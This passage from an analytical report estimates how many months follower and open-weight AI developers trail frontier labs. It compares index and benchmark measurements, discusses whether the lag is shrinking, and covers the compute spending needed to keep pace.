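All these lags start from the day a leader made a model available, which may be months after the leader first had it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so counting from the release instead of the announcement would make a follower that matched o3 look almost four months closer to the frontier. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before releasing it to the public.

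Some models stay private for longer. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Such a model affects research before it appears in any index, and followers cannot train on its answers. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too short, both because some models are unreleased and because followers do worse on private tests.

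If leaders always held models back for three months, the true lag would be three months longer than the measured one, but its trend would be the same. If leaders started holding models back longer, whether for safety or to hinder copying, the measured lag would shrink even if no follower had improved. Outsiders cannot rule this out. Followers also have unreleased models, though Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only twelve days after announcing it.

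### Whether the lag is shrinking

The table sets earlier and later results from the same series side by side. The Epoch AI figures come from two different methods.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average | 3.5 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at release | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 2.2 to 3.4 months (April to June 2026) |
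| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, at release | 2.3 months (July 2024), 4.3 months (January 2025) | 3.1 months (July 2026), 2.1 months (November 2026) |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| 17 benchmarks | Smallest lag around January 2025 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones (2026) |

The trend depends largely on the starting point. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag has grown since R1 on public and private tests alike, while on the Intelligence Index it has fallen steeply since V3. DeepSeek released those two models less than four weeks apart, and neither is a typical follower. V3 did not reason before answering, so it scores badly on an index of today's hard tests, while R1 caught up with the leaders just as they had begun to scale up reinforcement learning.

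SemiAnalysis makes the strongest claim that the lag is shrinking. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and tests each era's models on that era's benchmarks to avoid judging old models by new tests. It finds that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. But there are only three intervals to compare, and by the time a follower matches the first model of an era, the leaders have usually released better ones. Followers could therefore match the first reasoning model sooner and still trail the best one by as long as before.

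The best evidence that the lag has really shrunk comes from cybersecurity, because AISI ran the same 70 tasks on old and new models. But Epoch AI's later figure of 6 to 7 months is at the top of AISI's 2026 range. On general ability, the lag has probably stayed roughly steady since 2024, at about two to six months on public tests, with large swings between releases. On private tests, the lag appears to be longer and to have grown since R1, though the data are weaker.

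### What it takes to keep a lag steady

By the lag formula, a follower stays the same distance behind only if its spending grows as fast as the leader's or if it gains efficiency from another source. Followers seem to have done some of both. Training compute for the best open-weight models rose perhaps sixfold in the 19 months from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, while Epoch AI's trend implies a rise of about thirteenfold at the frontier. With the same inputs as in the earlier examples, the formula predicts that this shortfall would add three and a half months to the lag. No such increase appeared on the public indices, as was also the case with DeepSeek's own models.

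Whether a lag is surprisingly short depends on which budgets are compared. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States as in China. With the same inputs, the formula gives a lag of 15 months for that difference. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That sevenfold difference gives a lag of nine and a half months, close to the seven or eight that Epoch AI and CAISI measured for Chinese models. National totals are a poor guide to any one company's resources, but chips are closer to what training requires than investment is. Measured by chips, Chinese developers' lag is only slightly shorter than their compute would predict.

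A follower that relies on shared methods has to spend much more each year to keep its lag steady. If frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a follower that spent $10 million on a training run in 2024 would have needed about $120 million in 2026 to stay equally far behind.
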